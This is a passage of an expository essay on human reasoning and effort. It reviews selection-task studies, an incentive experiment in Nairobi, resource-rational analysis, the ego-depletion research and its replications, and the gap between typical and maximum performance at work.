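Stanovich and West answered with further data on ability. In one version of the task, about travel destinations, only 17 of 214 students made the logically correct choice. Those 17 averaged 1,270 out of 1,600 on the SAT, compared with 1,195 for students who made the choice that Oaksford and Chater defend. Stanovich and West inferred that the logical interpretation is probably the better one. They relied on Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's principle that the better people understand a correct rule of reasoning, the more willing they are to accept it.

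That principle gives an awkward result in another of their problems. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test always detects it, but gives a positive result for 5 per cent of people who do not have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease? Out of 1,000 people, the one with the disease will test positive, and so will about 50 of the others, so the probability is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. But students who answered more than 90 per cent had higher ability scores than those whose answers the researchers counted as correct.

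Stanovich and West took this as a sign that the usual standard might not suit the problem, or that students who got it right had not reasoned in the expected way. The second explanation is plausible, because they counted any answer below 10 per cent as correct, including that of a student who ignored the test and wrote "one in a thousand". The first is hard to accept, since the person in the problem was chosen at random and nothing else is known about her. Able people's answers can therefore be some guide to the right standard, but a calculation that anyone can check is a better guide.

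Stanovich and West explained the different patterns by supposing that people have two kinds of thinking. One is fast and automatic and draws on everyday context, while the other is slow and deliberate and can set context aside. In the drinking problem, both lead people to choose the beer drinker and the under-age customer, so ability should matter less. The 143 students who solved a drinking problem had SAT scores only 36 points higher than the 72 who did not, compared with a difference of 83 points in the destinations problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns against treating the fast system as irrational, because mathematical models of rational inference work best for vision and the control of movement, which are fast and automatic. This is compatible with Stanovich and West's view that automatic thinking usually serves people well and misleads them mainly in unusual problems.

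### A month's income for a correct answer

Economists often suspect that people make mistakes in experiments because they have no good reason to think hard. If so, the mistakes should disappear when the stakes are high enough. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first worked on one kind of problem without a bonus, and then on another kind with one. Some could earn 130 Kenyan shillings, or about $1.30, for a correct answer. The others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income. They assigned the two bonuses at random and told the students repeatedly that the money was real.

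The small bonus barely changed how long the students spent on the problems. With the large bonus they spent about 40 per cent longer than with the small one, so they were probably trying harder, but their accuracy hardly changed. In the selection task with numbers and colours, average time rose from just under three minutes to nearly four, but 19 per cent of answers were correct with the small bonus and 14 per cent with the large one. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the results make an improvement of more than 3 percentage points unlikely. In the bar version, 59 per cent answered correctly with the small bonus and 62 per cent with the large one, which could also be due to chance.

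The large bonus clearly helped only with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 shillings for the ball, but then the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120, so the correct answer is 5. On two questions of this kind, correct answers rose from 38 to 48 per cent. Some students had evidently been able to find the right answer but had not taken the trouble to check their first one. The researchers also told 68 economists and students of economics how well the participants had done without a bonus, and asked them to predict the results with each bonus. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about a quarter and the large one by another quarter.

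Lack of effort therefore explains some errors, but few of those in the selection task. The students also had enough time, since the session allowed up to 100 minutes and nobody used all of it. Within each group, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder does not easily provide it.

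The students were also confident, rating their certainty about the selection tasks at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to look for another, however much she wants the money, just as a reward for checking doesn't help the accountant who hasn't noticed a suspicious figure. Very large rewards may also do harm. Dan Ariely and his colleagues reported in 2009 that people offered such rewards often did worse on tests of memory, creativity and motor skill. If pressure lowered some of the Nairobi students' scores while effort raised others, the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

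By the schema's standard, the students had a reason to try and suitable conditions, so their failure is good evidence that most of them could not solve the abstract selection task alone. They may still have been able to recognise the solution. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that about 9 per cent of American students solved the task alone, compared with about three-quarters of groups of five or six. If each member has a 9 per cent chance of finding the answer, only about 40 per cent of groups would include someone who found it (1 − 0.91⁵ = 38 per cent; 1 − 0.91⁶ = 43 per cent). Many groups must therefore have reached the answer through discussion. A short conversation is unlikely to have taught them logic from scratch, but they may only have needed to learn to look for a card that could break the rule.

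### What a limited mind should do

The explanations so far of why people reason badly apply the same standard to everyone. Another response is that limited memory and time change the standard, an idea the philosopher Christopher Cherniak developed in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). The intuitive standard, that a rational person's beliefs should all be consistent with one another, would take too long to check. Each belief may be true or false, so 140 independent beliefs have 2¹⁴⁰ possible combinations of truth and falsity, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the figure of 1.4 × 10⁴² but mistakenly describes it as the number of pairs of beliefs, of which there are only 9,730. Checking the pairs is not enough, because three beliefs can be inconsistent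 even when any two of them are consistent.

Cherniak concludes that rationality requires people to draw *some* of the sensible conclusions from their beliefs and to remove *some* of the inconsistencies, but not all of them. Someone who believes that the concert starts at seven, that the journey takes an hour and that it is now half past six should realise that she will be late. If she never drew such easy conclusions, it would be hard to see why we should say she had those beliefs. But she can still be rational if she fails to notice a remote consequence of two things she learned years apart.

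Some philosophers keep complete consistency as an ideal and treat Cherniak's point as one about human beings. They compare the ideal reasoner to a physicist's frictionless surface, and say that people reason better the closer they come to the ideal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists go on to add friction to their models, while many philosophers stop at the ideal. The ideal can still help us compare two reasoners, but a person with ten minutes can't use it to decide which of her beliefs to check. Cherniak's requirement is also vague about this, since "some" could mean very few. The requirement helps us decide whether someone is rational enough to have beliefs, but a student who fails the selection task meets it easily.

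Resource-rational analysis gives a more exact standard. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set it out in 2020, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a focus of current research. It asks which way of thinking, among those that a person's brain can carry out, gives the highest expected value once we subtract the cost of thinking:

*net value = expected value of the result − cost of the thinking*

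Suppose a student will win £10 if she answers a question correctly. If she answers at once, she has an even chance of being right. Each minute of thought improves her chances, but only by half as much as the minute before. Each minute also costs her 75p that she could have earned by working.

| Minutes of thinking | Chance of being right | Expected prize | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
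| 0 | 50% | £5.00 | £0.00 | £5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | £7.00 | £0.75 | £6.25 |
| 2 | 80% | £8.00 | £1.50 | £6.50 |
| 3 | 85% | £8.50 | £2.25 | £6.25 |
| 4 | 87.5% | £8.75 | £3.00 | £5.75 |

She should stop after two minutes, although she will then be wrong one time in five. A third minute would add 50p to her expected prize but cost 75p. A mistake would not mean that she had reasoned badly, because thinking for longer would have been a worse use of her time. It also would not show that she was unable to do better, because she had a reason to stop, like the tired pianist who decides that an audience is not worth the effort.

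If the prize rises to £1,000, she should now think for nine minutes, because the ninth minute still adds 78p to the expected prize, while the tenth adds only 39p. This raises her chance of being right to almost 90 per cent. Some limits remain however large the prize. If a problem requires her to hold more in memory than she can, she cannot use the necessary method, and the analysis must be limited to the methods that remain.

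One objection is that this can excuse any error. If the student answers at once, a theorist can say that her time must be worth more than £2 a minute, because the first minute of thinking would have added exactly £2 to her expected prize. If she refuses to check an answer, the theorist can say that she finds checking unpleasant. A theorist who infers the value of her time or her dislike of checking from her behaviour, and then uses it to show that the behaviour was rational, has not explained the behaviour. Macphail's critics made the same objection to his use of unspecified contextual variables.

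Lieder and Griffiths can answer the objection by measuring the costs separately, or by predicting how behaviour will change when the stakes do. The Nairobi experiment tested one such prediction. Students first said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below an arbitrary number, and then estimated the quantity. The arbitrary number was close to either 20 or 80, and it pulled their estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. In a 2018 model by Lieder and his colleagues, people start from such a number and adjust their estimate until further adjustment is not worth the time, so a larger reward should weaken the number's influence. Enke and colleagues found that raising the number by 60 raised the average estimate by about 30 whether the bonus was small or large, and on that basis they reject the model's explanation.

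A defender of the model could reply that the students did not know whether their estimates were too high or too low, so they had no reason to expect more adjustment to help. A 2010 study by Joseph Simmons and his colleagues provides independent evidence for this reply. In it, paying people for accuracy did move their estimates further from the number when they knew in which direction to adjust. The model may therefore be right about people who know the direction but wrong about the Nairobi students.

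## Self-control that fails after effort

Extra money hardly improved the Nairobi students' reasoning, but in other experiments a reward seemed to cancel the effects of tiredness. Those experiments concern *ego depletion*, a supposed decline in self-control after people have exerted it. Self-control here means overriding an impulse or habit, for example by persisting with a frustrating puzzle. Psychologists first attributed the decline to a supply running low, and later to a loss of willingness. Many now doubt that a few minutes of self-control cause much decline.

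### Radishes and cookies

In 1998 the American psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues published the experiment that made the idea famous. They asked 67 students to skip a meal before coming to the laboratory. Some then sat in a room that smelled of baking, in front of chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. The experimenter told half of this group to eat only radishes and the other half to eat only cookies, then left for about five minutes so that they would be tempted. The remaining students saw no food.

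Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. The task was impossible, and the researchers measured how long each student kept trying. Those who had resisted the cookies gave up after 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 18.9 minutes for those who had eaten cookies and 20.9 minutes for those who had seen no food. Eating cookies made little difference compared with seeing no food, so resisting them seemed to have made students less persistent.

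Baumeister and his colleagues inferred that resisting food and persisting with a puzzle draw on the same limited supply. Two years later, the review *Self-regulation and depletion of limited resources* also concluded that self-control "relies on a limited, consumable resource", and compared it to a muscle. On this theory, the students who gave up early were like the exhausted pianist who stumbles however much she wants to play well. But their persistence times also fit the explanation that they felt they had done enough for an experimenter who had kept them from the cookies.

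Nobody has convincingly identified the resource that self-control is supposed to use up. Some researchers suggested blood glucose, but *Attentional and motivational mechanisms of self control* objects that mental effort uses only a tiny part of the glucose available to the brain.

### Twenty-five cents an ounce

If the students had run out of some resource, a reward should not have helped them much. Muraven and Slessareva tested this with three experiments in *Mechanisms of Self-Control Failure* (2003). In the first, students spent five minutes either trying not to think about a white bear, which takes self-control, or memorising words, which takes less. They then worked on impossible puzzles. Those who had suppressed their thoughts gave up after about 20 minutes if they had no special reason to continue. If they believed that the research might help people with Alzheimer's disease, they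 lasted about 31 minutes, no less than the students who had memorised words.

In the second experiment, students gave a short speech, and some had to avoid saying "um" and "er". Everyone could then practise a frustrating game in which they steered a ball around a maze. When the experimenter said that practice would hardly help, the students who had controlled their speech practised for 165 seconds and the others for 242. When the experimenter said that practice might help, those who had controlled their speech practised for 341 seconds and the others for 315.

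In the third experiment, students watched a comedian, either freely or while hiding their amusement. They were then paid by the ounce to drink as much as they liked of an orange drink made with vinegar instead of sugar. Those who had hidden their amusement drank about 9 ounces at 1 cent an ounce and about 22 at 25 cents. With a sweet version of the drink, neither the pay nor the earlier task made a clear difference. Muraven and Slessareva took this to mean that the earlier effort affected only tasks that need self-control, not the students' general willingness to do things. They concluded that depleted people are "not unable, but perhaps unwilling" to control themselves.

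The evidence for this was weaker than the averages suggest. Most of the groups had only ten to twenty people. At 1 cent an ounce, students who had freely watched the comedian drank 17.5 ounces and those who had restrained themselves drank 9, but this difference could have been due to chance, so it is not clear that there was any loss for the higher pay to restore. In the second experiment, the incentive did not help the students who had controlled their speech significantly more than it helped the others.

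### Explanations without a supply

In 2012 Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed that exerting self-control changes what people want and notice, rather than using up a limited resource. In their view, people who have just done something because they ought to become keener to do something they enjoy. They also pay more attention to possible rewards and less to signs that they need to control themselves. A student who has resisted eating cookies therefore cares less about the puzzle she is given next and is slower to notice that her concentration is slipping. In *Beyond limited resources*, Inzlicht and Schmeichel describe failures of self-control as "the product of shifting priorities".

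In 2013 Robert Kurzban and his colleagues set out to explain why demanding tasks feel effortful. They pointed out that the mental processes people use for such tasks can do only one or a few things at a time, so someone who is using them for a puzzle cannot also use them to plan her weekend. Economists call the value of the best alternative an opportunity cost, and Kurzban and his colleagues think that people feel it as effort. When the alternatives become valuable enough compared with the task, the feeling motivates them to switch. The calculation resembles resource-rational analysis, but people feel the result without having to work it out.

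This theory still includes a limited resource, but use does not deplete it. Similarly, two pupils cannot play different pieces on one piano at the same time, but the piano is just as available after an hour's practice.

Both theories easily explain why higher pay helps. According to Inzlicht and Schmeichel, it gives the student a new reason to care about the task and focus on it, while according to Kurzban and his colleagues, it makes the task worth more than the alternatives. The theory of Kurzban and his colleagues also predicts that people will do worse if the alternatives improve, for instance if their phone is on the table, even when they have used no self-control beforehand.

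### Saving what is left

Muraven and Slessareva suggested two ways in which people could have a reduced supply of self-control and still respond to a reward. Self-control may get harder to exert as the supply falls, much as water gets harder to draw from a well that is drying up. People may also be less willing, consciously or not, to use what remains in case they need it later.

Suppose a rested student has 10 units of self-control and wants to keep 5 for the rest of the day. A task takes 5 units to do well, so she does it well. If an earlier task has used 3 units, she has 7 left, is willing to use only 2, and gives up early. If she is paid enough, she is willing to keep only 2, so she can use 5 and do as well as if she were rested, even though the earlier task has still reduced her supply. If earlier tasks had used 8 units, she would have 2 left and could not do the task well for any reward.

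An incentive that restores performance therefore does not rule out a limited supply. It shows that the student had enough left for this task and the immediate obstacle was her unwillingness to use it. Similarly, if a higher fee gets the exhausted pianist to play at full strength, she may still have been holding back because she was short of energy and had another recital the next day.

The theories differ more clearly over what happens to people who are extremely tired, and over what happens after the paid task.

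| Explanation | Effect of higher pay | Effect on a later task |
|---|---|---|
| The supply has run out | Little or none | Poor performance until the supply recovers |
| People save what is left | Restores performance if enough is left | Worse performance, because the paid task used more of the supply |
| Priorities have shifted | Restores performance if it makes people care again | No loss of capacity, though people may become less willing |
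| Other uses of the mind seem better | Restores performance if the task becomes worth more than they are | No loss of capacity; depends on what the later task is worth |

In *Conserving Self-Control Strength* (2006), Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley looked for signs that people save self-control for later. In their first experiment, 93 students either tried not to think about a white bear or did multiplication problems, and then held one hand in ice water for as long as they could. Beforehand, the experimenter told them they would finish by watching a very funny comedian. Half expected to have to keep a straight face.

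| First task | Expected to keep a straight face later | Expected just to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a thought | 59 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Multiplication | 102 seconds | 129 seconds |

The students who had already exerted self-control and expected to need more of it took their hands out soonest. They also rated saving their energy as more important than the others did, although only at about 8 on a scale that went up to 25. In a second experiment, people who had exerted self-control did worse at spotting numbers on a screen when they expected a later task full of distractions, but not when they expected hard arithmetic. This suggests that the prospect of another unpleasant task was not enough to put them off. Muraven and colleagues also found that people who held back did better on the later task. We should expect this if they were saving something, and a shift in priorities alone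 does not obviously explain it.

In *Erratum to "Motivation, personal beliefs, and limited resources all contribute to self-control"*, Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel (2013) gave about 200 students no tasks, one task or three tasks that required self-control. They told some of the students that the research would help people to live happier and healthier lives. All the students then answered questions that called for careful estimates, such as how much a dozen apples weigh. Hearing about the benefits of the research improved students' answers after one task, but had no clear effect after three. This fits the idea that their supply of self-control was by then too low for motivation to help. However, a worthy cause is not a very strong incentive, and £100 for good answers might still have worked. To apply Stemplowska's test of whether someone is unable or merely unwilling, the researchers would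 need to try much larger rewards.

People might also hold back effort to save a supply of willpower that does not exist. In 2010 Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported that self-control declined only in people who believed that willpower is limited. Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel found that encouraging a belief in unlimited willpower helped self-control after two tasks but not after four. The original 2010 study had only 60 participants, and Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, describe its statistical evidence as shaky.

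### Seventy-one laboratories

All these explanations assume that self-control declines after a short effort. That seemed well established in 2010, when Martin Hagger and his colleagues combined 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.62, where *d* is the difference between two groups' means in standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen rested person would outperform a randomly chosen depleted one about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

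But journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, and a small study needs a large difference to count as positive. The average effect in published studies can therefore be much too high. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, acknowledge that when other researchers corrected for this bias, the effect was close to zero. A later analysis that included unpublished work found a reliable effect only on standardised tests, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*.

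Researchers then published their plans in advance and ran the same experiments in many laboratories. The three largest such projects discussed here involved 71 laboratory samples in total. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) reported the first in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) organised another, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, whose many authors included Muraven, Inzlicht and Hagger. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) repeated an experiment that had found a medium-sized effect. Participants named the colours of misleading colour words and then had to look away from a flash on a screen.

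| Project | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

Only the last of these effects was statistically significant. It rose to 0.16 when the researchers excluded people who may have answered at random. With an effect of 0.06, a rested person would outperform a depleted one about 52 per cent of the time. An experiment would need roughly 4,400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

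Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected to the first project's task, a computer version of one in which people look for the letter "e". Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, explains that in the original task people first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to break the habit, following complicated rules on a page that was hard to read. The replication kept only the complicated rules. The objection is reasonable, because people with no habit to override may not need much self-control. But according to Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, Baumeister and Vohs probably would not have questioned the task if the results had been positive.

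The project Vohs led was partly an answer to this problem. Specialists in ego depletion suggested the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well they would work. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out letters on paper and then tried to solve impossible puzzles. The demanding version of the letter task required them to break a habit. In the other 16, people wrote a story, with or without difficult restrictions, and then made estimates like the one about the apples. The results were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.3, the size the researchers had specified for the comparison.

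Defenders of ego depletion can point out that Vohs and colleagues excluded 30 per cent of participants under rules they had set in advance, often for making too many mistakes in the letter task. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. It also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue. But the researchers had not assigned people to feel tired, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, deny that the project is evidence for or against the theory. If they are right, it is hard to see why the earlier and much smaller experiments, which used similar tasks, should count in its favour.

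### Minutes and hours

If a short effort has almost no effect on self-control, there is very little decline to explain, whether by a limited supply or by a change in motivation. Muraven and Slessareva's results may still show that people persist for longer when they have a good reason to. They do not show that a reward restored something, because the earlier task may not have taken anything away. Inzlicht and Schmeichel's theory also loses support, because they proposed it to explain the same decline. Kurzban's theory depends less on that decline, because it also covers the effort that people feel during a first task.

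The large replications cast doubt on ego depletion, but they do not rule out fatigue. In 2024 Baumeister and three colleagues defended a revised theory in which people conserve their willpower long before it runs out, and argued that longer tasks produce more reliable effects. They also claimed that researchers had firmly established ego depletion, a claim that is hard to reconcile with those replications. *Cognitive Reserve?*, a review from December 2024, concludes that the weak evidence undermines the theory that willpower is a limited supply.

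The evidence is stronger for longer tasks. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and his colleagues in Paris had people do hard or easy mental tasks for more than six hours. By the end of the day, the group with hard tasks more often chose small rewards that came soon and took little effort. They also had more glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use for signalling, in a part of the brain involved in self-control. The researchers suggested that self-control becomes harder to exert as glutamate builds up. The effect resembles that of a resource running low, but the cause would be a substance accumulating.

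Erica Ordali and her colleagues in Italy reported in 2024 that people who had spent only 45 minutes on tasks requiring self-control then behaved more aggressively in games with other players than people who had done easier versions. The front of their brains also showed more of the slow electrical waves typical of sleep. This suggests that the tired players differed physically from the others, which we would not expect if they had simply lost interest. But a physical change could make them less willing to control themselves, less able to, or both. To find out which, researchers would have to offer tired people much larger rewards and measure how well they did on both the rewarded task and the next one.

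## Supermarket cashiers who work more slowly than they can

Offering tired people a large reward is one way to compare what they do with what they could do. Work psychologists make the same comparison with employees, tired or not. They distinguish *typical performance*, which is how well someone does day to day, from *maximum performance*, which is how well she does when trying as hard as she can.

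The American psychologist Lee Cronbach first used these terms to classify tests. An ability test encourages people to get the best score they can. Cronbach wrote that a test of typical performance investigates "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*).

### Everyday speed and top speed

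In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied the distinction between typical and maximum performance to work. They studied about 1,400 new and experienced supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by each cashier's usual scanning speed and cancelled entries, which they took from the store's computer records. To measure maximum performance, they timed the same cashiers scanning standard trolleys of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could.

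The correlation between everyday speed and top speed was only 0.14 for the new cashiers and 0.32 for the experienced ones. If speeds follow a normal distribution, a new cashier in the faster half by top speed has about a 54 per cent chance of also being in the faster half on ordinary days, and an experienced one has about a 60 per cent chance. If the two speeds were unrelated, the chance would be 50 per cent.

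A low correlation suggests that the cashiers used different shares of their top speed. A cashier who can scan 30 items a minute but usually works at 60 per cent of that speed scans 18, while a colleague who can scan only 24 but works at 90 per cent scans almost 22. The low correlation does not by itself show that the cashiers worked below their top speed. If each had worked at exactly 70 per cent of it, the correlation would have been perfect. Researchers have recently studied a similar question in language models by measuring how fully they use their capabilities.

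Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli named three conditions for maximum performance. People must know that someone is evaluating them, they must have accepted an instruction to do their best, and the evaluation must be short enough for them to stay focused. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, match these conditions to three choices people normally have at work: whether to work on the task, how hard to work, and how long to keep it up. The conditions are meant to take away these choices and so ensure, in terms of the schema, that the agent tries. If everyone is trying hard, the remaining differences between people should mostly be differences in ability.

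Sackett later added that maximum performance is what someone can produce on demand, which excludes lucky streaks. For example, he said he could make 7 out of 10 free throws in basketball when he concentrated, so 10 in a row would be luck. A player with that success rate has about a 3 per cent chance of making all of any given ten throws (0.7¹⁰), and will eventually do so if she plays for long enough. Researchers who take someone's best day as her maximum therefore risk mistaking luck for ability.

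### Five minutes with someone watching

The cashiers' results did not show that effort made the difference, because nobody had measured how hard they were trying. Klehe and Anderson measured effort in an experiment with 138 students. Each student spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer equipment on two retailers' websites. The work was dull, the computer had games on it, and the students were alone. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left. The computer recorded everything the students did.

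| | Alone, before | With the experimenter watching | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Relevant clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Correlation between output and time on task | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Correlation between output and knowledge | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The students found about a third more prices per minute when the experimenter was in the room. Their search methods did not become more efficient, so the increase probably came from effort. Their knowledge of computers and the internet also predicted their output better, as we would expect if effort varied less. They had been slowing down before the experimenter came in, but they sped up immediately. This shows that boredom or tiredness had made them less willing to work quickly, though they could still do so for at least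 five minutes.

The experiment does not fully support the claim that everyone tries hard under these conditions. The students spent more time on the task while the experimenter watched, but the time they spent varied as much as before, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points in both periods. Students who spent more time on the task still found more prices. Klehe and Anderson mention an earlier finding by Kirk and Brown that people's confidence in their abilities and their need for achievement were related to their scores on a test of maximum performance. A supervisor who stands behind a cashier can make her work harder, but may not make her work as hard as she can.

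### How far apart the two kinds of performance are

The students' output while watched correlated 0.65 with their output beforehand and 0.49 with their output afterwards, both much higher than the cashiers' correlations. Measurement error lowered both figures, because five minutes is a small sample of work. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, which were 0.69 for the watched period and 0.75 for the one before it. This raises the first correlation to 0.65 ÷ √(0.69 × 0.75), or about 0.90. The students who did best alone were therefore largely the same students who did best while the experimenter watched.

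This makes it less likely that effort alone explains the cashiers' low correlations. A day's work differs from a timed trolley in many ways. Customers buy awkward items, labels are missing, and on quiet mornings there is nobody to serve. These situational defeaters affect the computer records even of a cashier who always does her best.

Sackett made a similar criticism in 2007. According to Klehe and Latham, he thought that a fair comparison of typical and maximum performance needs reliable measures of the same kind of behaviour, at the same level of detail and at the same time. Field studies generally don't meet these requirements, and short laboratory experiments cannot show how people perform over the long term. He concluded that little research had directly addressed how closely the two kinds of performance are related.

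Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman combined the available studies in 2012 and estimated the correlation between typical and maximum performance at 0.42. At that correlation, a worker whose maximum performance is in the top half has about a 64 per cent chance of being in the top half for typical performance. They also found that ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance. The time-related differences between studies that they examined had little effect on the correlation, which fits poorly with a theory in which short evaluations are supposed to matter. Their estimate may be too low because it includes studies with the faults that Sackett described.

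Klehe and Latham tried to avoid those faults in a study of 167 MBA students in Canada. Classmates used the same questionnaire to rate the students' teamwork under typical conditions and during a five-day period of maximum performance. Task-related knowledge and skill predicted both ratings, but motivation helped to predict only the typical one. Five days is a long time to work at full effort, but Klehe and Latham accepted this in exchange for more reliable ratings. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) reports a sharper contrast among 96 programmers and 181 employees who handled cash in vaults. Their general mental ability was related to maximum performance but not to typical performance. However, Klehe and Latham include this study among those that measured different things as typical and maximum performance.

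The distinction matters to employers because they often hire people for their maximum performance but pay for their typical performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with over 40,000 people, and found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and job performance. Ability test scores accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in measured performance. Robert Guion and John Campbell had suggested in the early 1990s that such correlations are low partly because the tests measure what people can do rather than what they choose to do on the job. The correlations are also low because supervisors' ratings contain a lot of error and employers have often already rejected the applicants with the lowest scores.

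### Ability, willingness and opportunity

Psychologists had long described performance as ability multiplied by motivation, much as Hull multiplied habit by drive. In 1982 Melvin Blumberg and Charles Pringle objected that this leaves out opportunity, the circumstances that help or hinder a person's work and that she can't directly control. On their account, performance depends on capacity, willingness and opportunity, and it will be poor if any of the three is very low.

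Blumberg and Pringle count tools, materials and time as opportunity. A cashier with a faulty scanner or too few minutes before closing lacks opportunity, however skilled and motivated she is. They count health, stamina and energy as capacity, along with knowledge and skill, so an exhausted cashier has less capacity. On Sosa's account, she keeps her innermost competence and is only in poor shape. Blumberg and Pringle's classification is more useful to a manager planning tonight's shift than to one deciding whether the cashier needs more training.

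Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli's conditions require a short evaluation so that it does not test persistence, which researchers in this tradition count as part of motivation. A cashier who slows down in her seventh hour then appears less motivated, even if she is working as hard as her body allows. To tell fatigue from low motivation, someone would have to watch her or pay her more in that hour. Klehe and Anderson's experimenter made a similar check by walking in after 45 minutes.

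Whether ability and motivation multiply is open to doubt. In 2018 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined studies that had measured ability, motivation and performance. Adding the effects of ability and motivation accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in job performance that the two could explain, and multiplying them contributed only the remaining 9 per cent. But multiplication could still be right, because adding gives almost the same results when workers differ little in ability and motivation. If performance is ability times motivation, and both range from 0.7 to 0.9 in a workforce, someone at 0.7 on both performs at 0.49, and raising either to 0.9 increases this to 0.63. Adding the two gains gives 0.77 for someone at 0.9 on both, while multiplying gives 0.81, a difference that ordinary measures of performance could easily miss. The difference becomes large only for people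 with almost no ability or motivation, and few of them keep their jobs.

### From a test score to a prediction

A prediction about single successes does not depend on how that dispute turns out. Suppose a cashier who has learned to recognise forged banknotes spots 95 out of 100 in a test with good light and plenty of time. At work she checks only 30 per cent of the forged notes that customers hand her. When she does check, conditions are suitable (her ultraviolet lamp works and nobody is hurrying her) 90 per cent of the time.

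Out of 1,000 forged notes, she checks 300. Conditions are suitable for 270 of those, and she recognises 95 per cent of the 270, or about 257. The proportion she catches is therefore

*300/1,000 × 270/300 × 256.5/270 = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.26.*

The 300s and 270s cancel, leaving 256.5 out of 1,000. The same cancellation works for any numbers, so the general rule is:

*chance of success = chance that the agent tries × chance that conditions are suitable, given that it tries × chance that it succeeds, given both.*

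Someone who used the test score of 0.95 as a prediction would expect the cashier to catch almost four times as many forgeries as she does. The rule covers only success that comes from trying to use the capacity in suitable conditions. Any forgeries she notices without checking because the colour is so bad, or catches by guessing under a broken lamp, have to be added separately.

By this calculation, perfect training would raise the proportion of forgeries she catches only to 27 per cent, and a perfect lamp and a patient queue would raise it to about 29 per cent. Checking twice as many notes would raise it to 51 per cent. An employer who knows only that she catches 26 per cent cannot tell what to change, because a cashier who checked every note in the same conditions but recognised only 28.5 per cent of forgeries would catch just as many.

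People may fail to try because they do not notice the occasion. In a chapter of *Intelligence and Personality* (Collis and Messick, 2001), David Perkins and Shari Tishman divide intelligent behaviour into sensitivity to an occasion, inclination to engage with it and ability to perform. They think the first two may account for the gap between what people can do and what they do, and that poor sensitivity may be the main difficulty. Suppose a cashier notices something odd about half of the forged notes she is handed and bothers to check 60 per cent of those. She then checks 30 per cent of all the forged notes (0.5 × 0.6). A bonus that made her check every note she found odd would raise this only to 50 per cent, because she would still not notice the other half.

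A forecaster can count fatigue in either the chance of success or the chance of suitable conditions. Suppose the cashier is tired for a quarter of the notes she checks, whatever the state of the lamp, and then recognises only 60 per cent of forgeries. If suitable conditions need not include being rested, her average chance of success in them falls to about 0.86 (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.6), and she catches about 23 per cent of all forged notes. If suitable conditions do include being rested, they hold for only 67.5 per cent of her checks. She then catches about 19 per cent of all forged notes in suitable conditions and another 4 per cent while tired, which again makes 23 per cent. The forecaster can therefore make the prediction without deciding whether energy is part of a capacity, but has to keep to one way of counting, because lowering both chances for the same tiredness would count it twice.

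### Trying less when failure seems likely

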